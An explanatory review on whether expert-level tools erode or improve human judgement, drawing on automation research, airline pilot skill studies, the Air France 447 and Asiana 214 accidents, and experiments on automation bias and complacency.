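# Do expert-level tools improve human judgement or erode it? Evidence from earlier technologies

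## What improving or eroding judgement means, and how it is measured

An expert-level tool is a machine or program that performs a skilled task at least about as well as a trained specialist. Autopilots, programs that diagnose illness, pocket calculators, Go programs and AI chatbots all qualify for at least part of what they do. People often get better results while they have such a tool. Psychologists, engineers, doctors and teachers have studied for decades the separate question of whether these tools also improve or erode people's own judgement.

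An expert-level tool could improve its users' judgement by showing them many good answers and pointing out mistakes within minutes. It often also requires them to be thorough. For example, a program that will not run until the user enters every symptom makes them ask about every symptom. But the tool could also erode judgement if users lose the practice that built their skill and, because the tool is usually right, the habit of checking. Both could happen with the same tool, in different users or in the same user on different tasks.

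The expectation that tools will erode human abilities is at least as old as Plato. In the *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of the Egyptian god Theuth, who presents writing to King Thamus as an elixir of memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that people who trust written marks will stop exercising their memory, and that pupils who read widely without instruction will seem to know many things while remaining mostly ignorant. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) points out that few people believe literacy diminished human thinking. Thamus may still have been right about memorising. A tool can weaken the ability it replaces and leave the rest of the mind no worse, or better.

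### The terms

Judgement here means weighing evidence, noticing that something is wrong and deciding what to do next. Routine skill means carrying out a known, practised step. A pharmacist uses routine skill to count tablets, and judgement to decide whether an odd dose is the doctor's mistake or deliberate. The two can fade at different rates. According to Margondai and colleagues' summary, automation has left airline pilots' hand-flying skill largely intact but weakened their ability to work out what to do next.

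Suppose this pharmacist works with a program that screens prescriptions for dangerous combinations of drugs. *Aided performance* is how well she and the program do together. *Unaided performance* is how well she does alone, especially after a period of using the program, such as when the system is down. The distinction goes back at least to *Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991), which separated effects "with" a technology from effects "of" it, meaning whatever stays with people when they work without it. *Error catching* is how often she notices and corrects the program's mistakes. It has to be measured separately because someone who does well alone may still accept a program's answers without checking them.

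*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill a person once had, through lack of practice. The pharmacist used to know the common dangerous drug combinations by heart, but after ten years of leaving them to the program she no longer does. Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) popularised the word, arguing that employers cut labour costs by breaking skilled work into simple tasks. O'Toole (2017), in *Upskill Your Career*, found "de-skill" in print as early as 1938, when Britain's Chief of the Air Staff said that one could de-skill the manufacture of aircraft but not their inspection.

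*Never-skilling* is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work during training. A trainee pharmacist who has always had the program switched on may never learn which drug combinations are dangerous. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites a possible case in which a second-year hospital resident had a flawless AI-generated note but struggled to explain the reasoning behind it. *Upskilling* is a gain in unaided performance that comes from using a tool, as when the pharmacist reads the program's explanations and later spots a similar danger by herself.

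*Automation complacency* is checking an automatic system too little, so that its failures go unnoticed. The pharmacist stops looking up new drugs even though she knows the program sometimes misses them. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found complacency where other tasks competed for the operator's attention. *Automation bias* is using a machine's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself, as when she sees a green tick and never opens the patient's record. Either habit can produce an *omission error*, which is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. A *commission error* is following the machine when it is wrong. For example, the program recommends half the dose, and she halves it although the record shows why the patient needs the full amount.

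*Cognitive offloading* means using an outside aid, such as a shopping list, to do part of one's remembering, calculating or reasoning. It is often sensible, but people usually remember less of what they offload. *Outcome feedback* means learning soon afterwards whether one's judgement was right, as weather forecasters do daily. The pharmacist may never learn what happened to the patient, which makes it hard for her to tell whether her own judgement or the program has been more reliable.

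### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, set out the classic argument for erosion in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper chiefly about industrial control rooms. She argued that engineers who regard human operators as unreliable will automate everything they can. Operators are left with the tasks the engineers could not work out how to automate, and they typically have to watch the automatic system and take over when conditions become abnormal. The machine handles the easy cases, leaving the person with the rare hard ones, as happens to an airline pilot when an autopilot disconnects.

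But operators got their practice from the easy cases. Bainbridge noted that an experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. Physical skill of this kind decays without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching an automatic controller may have become a novice again. When the operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong already, and the situation calls for more skill than usual.

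Bainbridge expected thinking skills to decline without use too. People retrieve knowledge readily only when they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, which classroom teaching cannot replace. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations of operators could not be expected to have those skills, so deskilling would be followed by never-skilling.

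Even an operator who has kept their skill may not know the current state of the process. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act when an alarm sounds doesn't have time to do this.

The operator's remaining job is to monitor the system, which people do badly. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this because people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. The automatic system may also compensate for a fault, so that the trend isn't visible until it is beyond control.

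If a company installs a computer because it decides faster than the operator and takes more into account, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, because the operator can only assess whether the decisions look acceptable, using the same judgement that the company thought inadequate.

Her "final irony" is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training. She suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. Unknown faults can't be simulated, so she wanted training to focus on general strategies.

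Bainbridge's argument draws on scattered earlier studies; she did not measure operators before and after automation. It also depends heavily on operators having to act quickly, since she concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not pressed for time. Her reasoning therefore applies most directly to machines that run by themselves until a person has to take over within seconds or minutes. Users of a tool that only gives advice still decide every case, including the easy ones, so they lose practice only to the extent that they stop deciding and merely approve the advice.

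### How a good score can hide a loss

An invented example shows why such a loss of skill could go unnoticed for years. A tool gives the right answer in 95% of cases. A skilled user corrects half of its errors but wrongly overrides 2% of its right answers, and so ends up right in 95.6% of cases. A user whose skill has faded corrects a tenth of the errors and overrides no right answers, and so ends up right in 95.5%.

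| Per 1,000 cases (invented figures) | Skilled user | User with faded skill |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's right answers | 950 | 950 |
| Errors the user corrects | 25 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Right answers the user spoils | 19 | 0 |
| Right answers in the end | 956 | 955 |

With the tool, the skilled user scores 95 + 2.5 − 1.9 = 95.6%, and the user whose skill has faded scores 95 + 0.5 = 95.5%. The skilled user catches five times as many errors, but their aided scores differ by only one case in a thousand.

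This follows from the general formula for aided accuracy. If the tool's accuracy is *a*, and the user corrects a share *c* of its errors and wrongly changes a share *w* of its right answers, then aided accuracy is *a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *aw*. As the tool improves, the user gains less from correcting its errors and loses more by changing its right answers. Of these two users, the one whose skill has faded gets the higher aided score once the tool is right more than about 95.2% of the time.

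If the tool's accuracy drops to 70% on a kind of case it handles badly, and both users keep their habits, the skilled user's score falls to 83.6% and the faded user's to 73.0%. The gap between them grows from a tenth of a point to more than ten points. If the tool is no longer available, each user has only unaided skill to rely on.

If the tool never breaks down or goes away, and all mistakes are equally bad, the loss makes almost no difference. But if the tool's fifty errors include the dangerous ones, catching twenty more of them may be well worth nineteen needless corrections.

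### Which studies can show erosion

To detect erosion, a researcher has to compare how people perform without the tool after using it with how they would have performed had they never used it. In the simplest valid experiment, the researcher chooses at random who gets the tool and tests everyone before those people get it, while they have it and after they lose it.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) describes a small study of this kind with logic puzzles. The 124 people in the analysis had to put six objects in the one order that satisfied five constraints. Everyone first worked alone. For the next twenty minutes, two groups could buy hints from a simulated AI, one at a low price and the other at a higher price, while a control group had no hints. Then everyone worked alone again.

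All three groups improved between the two solo phases. The control group gained 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, the group with expensive hints 1.66 and the group with cheap hints 1.32. Because every group improved, only the comparison with the control group suggests that cheap hints may have slowed learning. However, the difference falls short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and final accuracy was about the same in every group.

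Wu and colleagues also used aided scores from the middle phase to predict performance in the last phase. Their predictions were too high for people who had asked for hints and too low for those who had not. This comparison is weaker than the one between groups, because people chose whether to ask.

Finding out whether a tool has changed people's judgement requires testing them without it, but that test alone proves little. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, a proposal for testing tools that help people check claims, Trattner (2026) stresses that a drop in performance when the tool is removed measures what the tool contributes at that moment and does not establish that anyone has lost a skill. Similarly, someone who reads badly without glasses has not necessarily damaged their eyesight by wearing them. Trattner calls for a later test, for example after one or two weeks, using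 claims people have not seen before so that they cannot rely on remembered answers.

The choice of comparison group matters as much. In Trattner's hypothetical example, people score 70% on the later test after practising with AI, 70% after practising without it and 60% after no practice. Whether the AI users' result counts as upskilling depends on whether they would otherwise have practised without AI or not practised at all. Improving on ordinary practice is hard. Assistants that guide users and withhold the answer can prevent losses, according to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), but earlier research had not shown them to be more effective than practice without AI.

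To measure whether people catch a tool's errors, a study must include some errors. Wu and colleagues could not test this because the hints in their puzzles were always correct. Trattner recommends mixing in wrong advice, independently of how hard each case is, and reporting separately how people respond to right and wrong advice. Otherwise, a user who distrusts all advice would seem very good at catching errors.

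Uneven dropout can also bias a randomized study. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), more people seem to have dropped out of the control group than out of the AI group, which may have inflated the difference between them. A study that finds no significant difference has not shown that there is none, because it may have been too small to detect one.

Comparing professionals before and after a tool arrives gives weaker evidence when there is no group that went without it, because caseloads, staff and working methods can change over the same months. A fall in unaided performance is then a reason to suspect that the tool eroded judgement, but further work has to rule out the other explanations.

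Surveys cannot show erosion, because they record what people believe about their skills. Scientific American reported that 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians in a survey of US health-care workers worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, which shows only that the worry is common. Repeated surveys have the same problem. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed people over three waves and treated their confidence ratings as signs of "skill erosion", but people can lose confidence while their ability stays the same, or because they realise they never had the ability.

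Correlations between use and ability have a different weakness, which is that they don't show which one affects the other. Margondai and colleagues describe two such correlations. In one study, people who used AI tools more did worse on critical thinking, but people who find reasoning hard may turn to AI more often. In a meta-analysis of 57 studies covering more than 400,000 older adults, people who used technology more had a lower risk of cognitive impairment, but people whose minds are failing may stop using their computers.

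Randomised experiments are better at showing how a tool affects learners over hours or weeks than how it affects experts over a career. Trattner warns that a test after one week cannot establish effects that last for months, and an experienced professional may take years to lose a skill. Few employers would make randomly chosen staff work without a useful tool for that long.

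## Airline pilots and cockpit automation

Airline pilots have worked with automatic flight systems since the first commercial jets of the 1950s. Researchers can test pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off, and flight recorders capture second by second what crews did when it disconnected in the air. The evidence on which skills pilots retain is therefore unusually detailed, although little of it comes from randomised experiments.

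### What each system took over

A pilot flying by hand on instruments scans the displays of speed, altitude, heading and attitude (the angle of the nose and wings), works out a correction, moves the controls and starts again. Meanwhile somebody has to know where the aircraft is, what the chart requires next and whether the instrument readings make sense.

The autopilot took over moving the flight controls, and the autothrottle took over setting engine power. The flight director calculates the corrections that pilots used to work out from the other instruments, and shows them as crossbars on the main display. A pilot who keeps the aircraft symbol lined up with the crossbars will follow the planned path. Pilots call flying without the crossbars "raw data" flying.

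The flight management computer took over most of the navigation. Crews used to follow a route by tuning in a series of radio beacons called VORs and resetting their equipment as they passed each point. Now they can enter the whole route before departure. The computer calculates distances, times and fuel, shows the aircraft's position on a map and moves on to the next leg by itself. A separate alerting system monitors the engines and instruments, reports failures and displays recommended actions for many of them.

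Pilots still have chances to practise. When the computer works out a new point to start descending, the crew must check it with a rough calculation of their own, and many airlines let pilots switch off automated systems now and then. A pilot who does both gets far more practice than one who has stopped flying.

### Sixteen pilots without their automation

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested how much skill these opportunities preserve. Its subjects were 16 pilots who flew Boeing 747-400s for US airlines. They averaged 17,844 flying hours, 73% of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. Each pilot spent about five hours on the experiment, most of it in a 747-400 simulator. A second pilot, working for the researchers, carried out tasks on request but did not point out problems or suggest solutions.

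The researchers first tested hand-eye skills at three levels of automation. At the highest level the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director were all on. At the middle level the pilot moved the controls by hand, following the flight director. At the lowest level the pilot flew on raw data. The researchers recorded an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or when the course needle reached the end of its scale.

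All 16 pilots had practised raw-data flying during their initial training, but only two said they still did so even sometimes. They coped fairly well anyway. During the arrival, they missed 4 of 48 speed assignments with full automation, 11 of 48 when they followed the flight director by hand and 7 of 48 on raw data, and these differences were not statistically significant. They went off course once in 96 hand-flown assignments. They did worst in the missed approach, when a crew gives up the landing and climbs away. There they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the two hand-flown conditions and 2 of 32 in the other.

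The pilots did worse at navigation. The researchers took away the flight management computer and asked them to fly an arrival, an approach and a missed approach using radio beacons. Every pilot had learned to do this in training, but none still practised it.

| Task without the flight management computer | Pilots who made an error |
|---|---|
| Tune in the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
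| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the missed approach point | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after the missed approach | 6 of 16 |

The missed approach point is where a crew must abandon the landing if they cannot see the runway. Four pilots passed two nautical miles or more to the east of it, and three others announced it at least three miles too early or too late. Four pilots read a lower altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then did not descend to it. Only one of the 16 pilots flew the whole sequence without an error of this kind.

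Nearly all the pilots could still operate the beacon equipment. Their serious errors happened because they did not go back to the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating this mental picture is "flat-out intellectual work".

The researchers also disabled the alerting system without telling the pilots and introduced three instrument faults. When the pilot's own altimeter began to lag, all 16 remarked that something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. When the heading indicator drifted, six pilots followed it off course. In the last fault, every airspeed display was wrong, and 15 of the 16 pilots slowed until they set off the stick shaker. This device vibrates the control column to warn that the aircraft is close to a stall, in which the wings no longer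 produce enough lift. Fourteen pilots responded by lowering the nose, but only five added power. Half of them set off the shaker no more than twice, and the others between 4 and 13 times.

Fifteen pilots eventually diagnosed the false airspeed. Nothing in the cockpit showed the correct speed and no alert pointed to the fault, so even a pilot in constant practice might have reached the first warning. Half of the group then struggled for a long time, which is better evidence of weak skill than reaching the first warning.

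About every two minutes, except during the faults, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally or something else. With full automation they were thinking about something else 20% of the time, compared with 12% when they followed the flight director by hand and 7% on raw data. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = .56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and set off the stick shaker more often (r = .76). Casner and colleagues suggest that some pilots use the time automation frees to follow the flight closely, and so keep their skills, while others think about something else and lose them.

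That explanation fits the data, but so do others. A pilot who daydreams during a test will make mistakes whether or not their skills have faded, and some people may be less attentive in everything they do. Researchers would have to follow the same pilots for years to distinguish these possibilities.

The small sample also leaves the figures very uncertain. With 16 pilots, a correlation of .56 is compatible with a true value from about .1 to .8, and 7 errors out of 16 are compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 70%. Casner and colleagues had no comparison group of pilots who navigated by beacon every week, and no record of how well these pilots had once done it. They inferred a loss of skill because the pilots did poorly at something they had learned and then stopped doing. That makes deskilling likely, but they did not measure it directly.

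### Whether hand-flying fades too

In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer measured forgetting directly. They trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them again. According to Casner and colleagues, the pilots kept the hand-eye skills they had learned well, but became significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of completed steps and recognising abnormal situations.

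The two studies make up for each other's weaknesses. Mengelkoch and colleagues could show a loss of skill because they knew how good their pilots had been, but those pilots had stopped flying altogether. Casner and colleagues tested working pilots but did not know how good they had once been. Both studies found the same difference between manual and mental skills, which makes it more credible that leaving navigation to a computer has some of the same effect as not navigating at all.

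Researchers who measured hand-flying more precisely have found that it fades too. In 2010, Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues studied how airline pilots' recent flying related to their manual handling. Casner and colleagues describe the result as "rustiness", with few errors serious enough to matter in operation. For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hörmann tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots, far more than Casner's team had. Each pilot flew a landing approach by hand on raw data, and the researchers compared captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did.

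*A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) found a significant effect of practice and training on manual flying among 57 Airbus pilots who flew a 45-minute approach and landing. *Stirring the Pot*, a study of how pilots move the sidestick, also linked fine control to recent practice, especially in long-haul fleets.

Most of the apparent conflict between "largely intact" and "eroded" comes from what each team measured. Casner and colleagues recorded an error only when a pilot strayed far enough to matter in operation. Haslbeck and Hörmann measured the size of every deviation, so they could detect a pilot getting slightly worse while staying within safe limits. Casner and colleagues also had no short-haul pilots to compare with their 747 crews, so they could not have seen the difference that Haslbeck and Hörmann found.

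Automation is also only part of the reason long-haul pilots get so little practice. They fly few sectors a month and take turns at the single landing in each. *Flying the Needles* therefore shows what happens when pilots do too little hand-flying, whether because of the autopilot or the roster. The pilots were not assigned to fleets at random, so long-haul crews may also differ from short-haul crews in other ways.

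According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?*, 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation, and performance on all five fell below the standard for a US airline transport licence. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, which suggests that pilots may not notice the decline. However, in *The Manual Flight Skill of Modern Airline Pilots*, Puentes reviewed voluntary incident reports about badly set-up landings and found no significant difference between crews of traditional and advanced cockpits. But these reports come only from people who choose to write them, and a pilot who does not notice a decline will not report it.

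### Air France 447

Simulators cannot show how much this matters to passengers. Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigators, the BEA, reconstructed the flight's last minutes from its recorders in their *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

The captain had gone to rest and left two co-pilots in the cockpit. At 2:10:05 the airspeed readings became false, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure speed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight controls also switched from "normal law", in which computers stop a pilot from stalling the aircraft, to "alternate law", which lacks that protection. The aircraft was otherwise working. The crew needed to keep it steady and follow the procedure for unreliable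 airspeed, which gives pitch and thrust settings to hold.

The co-pilot in the right-hand seat took the controls and, with abrupt movements, raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. His colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose, but not enough. At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously, and it went on for 54 seconds without either pilot mentioning it. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the co-pilot applied full power and pulled it up. When the captain came back, about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the water at 2:14:28.

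This is the kind of sudden handover that Bainbridge had warned about, and the pilots flew the aircraft poorly. But their case looks more like never-skilling than deskilling, because the BEA found that they had probably never had the relevant skill. Neither co-pilot had trained in hand-flying at high altitude, where an aircraft needs much gentler control movements, or in the unreliable-airspeed procedure at that height. Both had done a simulator exercise on false airspeed within the previous year, but without the many failure messages that appeared on the real flight. Both had spent their whole airline careers on Airbus jets with computerised controls.

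There are also some signs of lost practice. The right-hand pilot had flown 61 hours in the previous 30 days but had made only one landing, a long-haul pattern that Haslbeck and Hörmann later linked to less accurate flying. An internal Air France safety report, which the BEA cites, described the piloting abilities of long-haul pilots and of pilots trained from scratch as "sometimes poor". The captain, who had flown older types such as the Caravelle and the Boeing 737-200, did not recognise the stall either, though he arrived late and his colleagues could not explain what was happening.

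The displays made the problem much harder to diagnose correctly. The crew received no message that the airspeed readings disagreed. Another alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. The flight director's bars disappeared and reappeared, at times with an instruction to raise the nose, and following them would have made the stall worse. The stall warning was designed to stop when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so it went silent while the aircraft was deeply stalled. It started again when the right-hand pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the correct response.

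The right-hand pilot may also have misunderstood which mode the controls were in. His colleague read the change to alternate law aloud, but the BEA thought he might not have understood what this meant and might still have held the common belief that the aircraft could not stall. He may also have feared that it was flying too fast. The vibration that comes before a stall can feel like a sign of excessive speed, and some training documents associated it with both.

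The BEA found that other crews had made some of the same mistakes. In the earlier cases it studied, where airspeed readings failed in cruise, crews never carried out the emergency manoeuvre, and almost all who heard the stall warning thought it irrelevant. Those crews did not lose their aircraft, so the handling of flight 447 still needs an explanation. But mistakes that almost every crew makes point to training and cockpit design more than to two pilots being out of practice.

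A French court has since come to a similar view. *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (AFP, 2026) reports that the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter on 21 May 2026 and called them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash. According to Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*, the court held that the companies could have prevented it by dealing sooner with known risks, including probe icing and inadequate pilot training. The ruling reversed a 2023 acquittal, and both companies said they would appeal to France's highest court.

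### Asiana 214

The automation on flight 447 had disconnected, but four years later the crew of Asiana Airlines flight 214 crashed a Boeing 777 whose automation was working as designed. On 6 July 2013 the aircraft came in too low and too slow at San Francisco and struck the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on the accident in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

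The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was still training on the 777. The airport's electronic guidance for the descent was out of service, so he had to judge the approach by eye. While correcting the descent, he unintentionally put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, which left the throttles at idle and did not control speed. Asiana's crews had an informal habit of switching both flight directors off and then one back on, which would have returned the autothrottle to its speed-keeping mode. The NTSB's slides show that this crew never had both off at once, so the mode did not change. When the monitoring pilot called out "speed", the plane was at 90 feet and flying at 110 knots against a target of 137, and it was too late to recover.

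Roger Cox, who investigated the flight operations for the NTSB, wrote that all three pilots in the cockpit told investigators they had expected the autothrottle to keep the selected speed. Their error was mainly a false belief about the autothrottle, which no amount of hand-flying would have corrected directly. The NTSB listed inadequate descriptions of these systems in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training as a contributing factor.

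Yet any pilot who looked at the airspeed could have seen the problem, whatever the autothrottle was doing, and the NTSB named inadequate monitoring of airspeed as part of the probable cause. It also criticised the captain's training in visual approaches. Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and the NTSB recommended that the airline have its pilots fly manually more often, in training and on normal flights. Lack of practice may therefore have contributed, because a pilot who regularly sets the power himself has more reason to keep checking the speed. But the NTSB had no earlier measure of how well this crew flew by hand, so the accident can't show whether their skills had declined.

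### The accident record

Both accidents involved jets from the safest generation yet built. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts Western-built airliners by cockpit technology. The third generation, from 1980, introduced electronic displays and flight management computers. The fourth, from 1988, added fly-by-wire controls, in which computers translate the pilot's movements and can block any that would take the aircraft beyond its safe limits.

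Over the ten years to 2025, fourth-generation jets had about 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, compared with 0.14 for third-generation jets. Loss of control in flight was the biggest cause of fatal accidents over the last 20 years, and its rate is 91% lower for fourth-generation jets than for third-generation ones. No fourth-generation jet had a fatal loss-of-control accident in the last decade.

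These figures measure how pilots perform with automation, so they cannot show whether pilots have become worse at flying without it. Crews of both generations use autopilots, flight directors and flight management computers, so a comparison between them mostly reflects what fly-by-wire protection added. That protection works even for a pilot whose handling has deteriorated, as long as the computers are in normal law.

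The earlier change from second- to third-generation aircraft is more relevant to what Casner studied. The rate of fatal accidents in which crews flew a controllable aircraft into the ground or water fell by 87%, which Airbus attributes largely to better navigation displays, flight management computers and systems that warn of nearby terrain. The flight management computer, which left pilots unpractised at navigating by beacon, was therefore one of several changes that accompanied a large fall in fatal navigation errors. Pilots rarely have to navigate without it, so the loss of skill would have to do great harm on those occasions to outweigh the gain.

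The share of the improvement that came from technology is uncertain. Airbus acknowledges that training, regulation and cockpit teamwork improved over the same decades. Airlines that buy the newest jets may also have better maintenance or fly to better-equipped airports, and older jets do more of the cargo work. A jet's generation does not always match its age. Airbus puts the Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, in the third generation. In both of its crashes, in 2018 and 2019, false sensor readings triggered a system that automatically pushed the nose down. An automation failure can therefore count against the "less automated" group.

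Airbus also has an interest in the result, because its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. Its analysis leaves out the June 2025 Boeing 787 crash, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the cause. Including that crash would raise the fourth generation's ten-year rate by less than 0.01 per million flights, barely changing the comparison.

Figures from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, show a similar overall trend but do not separate the generations. The rate fell from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, according to ITTN's *IATA Figures Show 2025 was a Very Safe Year for Air Transport*.

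### Rules on manual flying

Regulators have responded to the accidents by asking for more practice, while leaving the automation in place. After flight 447, the BEA recommended that Europe's aviation regulator require regular exercises in manual handling and stall recovery, including at high altitude. It also wanted simulator sessions to include surprise, because crews already knew the standard exercises well.

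In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to have their pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. Since 2019 US rules have also required airlines to train pilots in simulators for hand-flown slow flight, unreliable airspeed and recovery from a full stall. In a 2022 circular, the FAA advised airlines to write opportunities for manual flying into their operating policies. Ordinary hand-flying on passenger flights is still largely recommended rather than required.

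Haslbeck and Hörmann proposed extra training for long-haul crews, or rosters that move them more often between long-haul and short-haul flying. Casner and colleagues warned that hand-flying with the flight director on probably does not maintain a pilot's skill at scanning the instruments. Of their 16 pilots, 11 practised that way at least sometimes, but only two practised with it off. Casner and colleagues also suggested that pilots follow the automation more actively, though they doubted whether people can keep paying attention to a system that rarely fails.

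The evidence that such measures work is weaker than the evidence for the problem. Haslbeck and Hörmann's results make it plausible that more landings keep hand-flying accurate, but they compared existing fleets rather than giving some pilots extra practice. In Casner's simulator, pilots who said they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training did no better on the three hidden faults than the other pilots. Casner's team suspected that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which does not prepare pilots for unfamiliar ones.

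The recent accident record is encouraging but does not establish whether the new training works. IATA counted no loss-of-control accidents in 2025. The only other such year was 2020, when the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet. The new training may have contributed to the 2025 result, but airlines were also replacing older jets with fly-by-wire ones during the same years. A better test would give the extra practice to randomly chosen crews and then present all the crews with a failure they had not been told to expect.

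Such a test would also have to cover more than handling the controls. Casner's pilots retained that skill best, and an hour of hand-flying exercises it most. A pilot who turns off the autopilot but keeps the map and the programmed route gets no practice in working out where the aircraft is or what has to happen next.

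## Experiments on how people watch and trust automatic systems

Practice maintains a skill, but an operator also has to notice when it is needed. The crew of Asiana 214 had a working airspeed display but reacted to it too late. An accident report cannot show whether automation caused a lapse like this, because nobody knows what the same crew would have noticed without it. Psychologists have therefore built simplified cockpits and control rooms where they choose when the machine fails and count how many failures people catch.

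### Steady and varying reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave 40 people a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. The participants tracked a target by hand and managed the fuel. An automatic routine detected malfunctions in the aircraft's systems, but it missed some, and the participants had to catch those themselves. For some participants the routine's reliability stayed the same, at either a low or a high level. For others it switched between the two levels every ten minutes.

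After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. But when participants only had to monitor the systems, they detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

People could evidently see the failures, but they missed them when they also had to handle tracking and fuel and the routine's steady behaviour gave them little reason to look. Monitoring may have gone so well when it was the only task because each session lasted only half an hour, about the limit Bainbridge gave for watching an uneventful display.

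### An aid that was right 88 times in 100

A machine that gives instructions can mislead people as well as fail to alert them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the classic experiment on both kinds of error in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes how it worked. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which needed almost constant attention. They also had to press the correct button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge went into its red zone.

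Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding to them. Out of 100 events, the aid was correct on 88, gave no message on six and gave a wrong instruction on six. The researchers told these students that the aid was imperfect and that the map and gauges were always correct.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses when the aid was right (of 88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
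| Events missed when the aid was silent (of 6) | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed (of 6) | 3.9 | – |
| Correct responses overall (of 100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid gave no alert for six of the events. Students with the aid missed 41% of these, compared with 3% for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students with the aid followed 65% of these, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six. They still did better overall than students without the aid, because it helped them on the other 88 events more than it hurt them on these 12. Their average score was almost exactly 88, the score they would have got by obeying the aid every time.

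The students did not think the aid was infallible. On average they estimated that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Those who felt it let them hand over responsibility made more omission errors (r = .44) and more commission errors (r = .66). Students who thought it gave more wrong instructions followed fewer wrong instructions (r = −.44), but this may only mean that those who followed a wrong instruction did not realise it was wrong.

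Following a wrong instruction is clear evidence of automation bias in this task, because the gauges showed the right answer. It is weaker evidence when the task is hard, since a doctor who accepts the software's wrong diagnosis might have made the same mistake alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of software for pathologists, describes a stricter measure that Goddard and colleagues proposed in 2012. Researchers record each person's own judgement first, then count only the cases in which the person abandons a correct judgement for the software's wrong one.

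### Professional pilots

Students earning course credit may not care much about a simulated gauge, but Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits made similar errors. In *Flight Crew Reliance on Automation*, a review for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, Wood (2004) reports that pilots in studies of this kind made errors on 55% of the occasions when the automation was wrong and they had correct information to check it against.

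In one simulated emergency, 19 of 20 experienced crews shut down an engine because of a false fire warning, although nothing else indicated a fire. The same pilots said in questionnaires that a warning message alone would not be enough to convince them. They believed they had seen other evidence of a fire, and Mosier's team found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A pilot's sincere account of having checked is therefore poor evidence that the check took place. After deciding to shut down an engine, the crews did carefully verify that they had the correct one.

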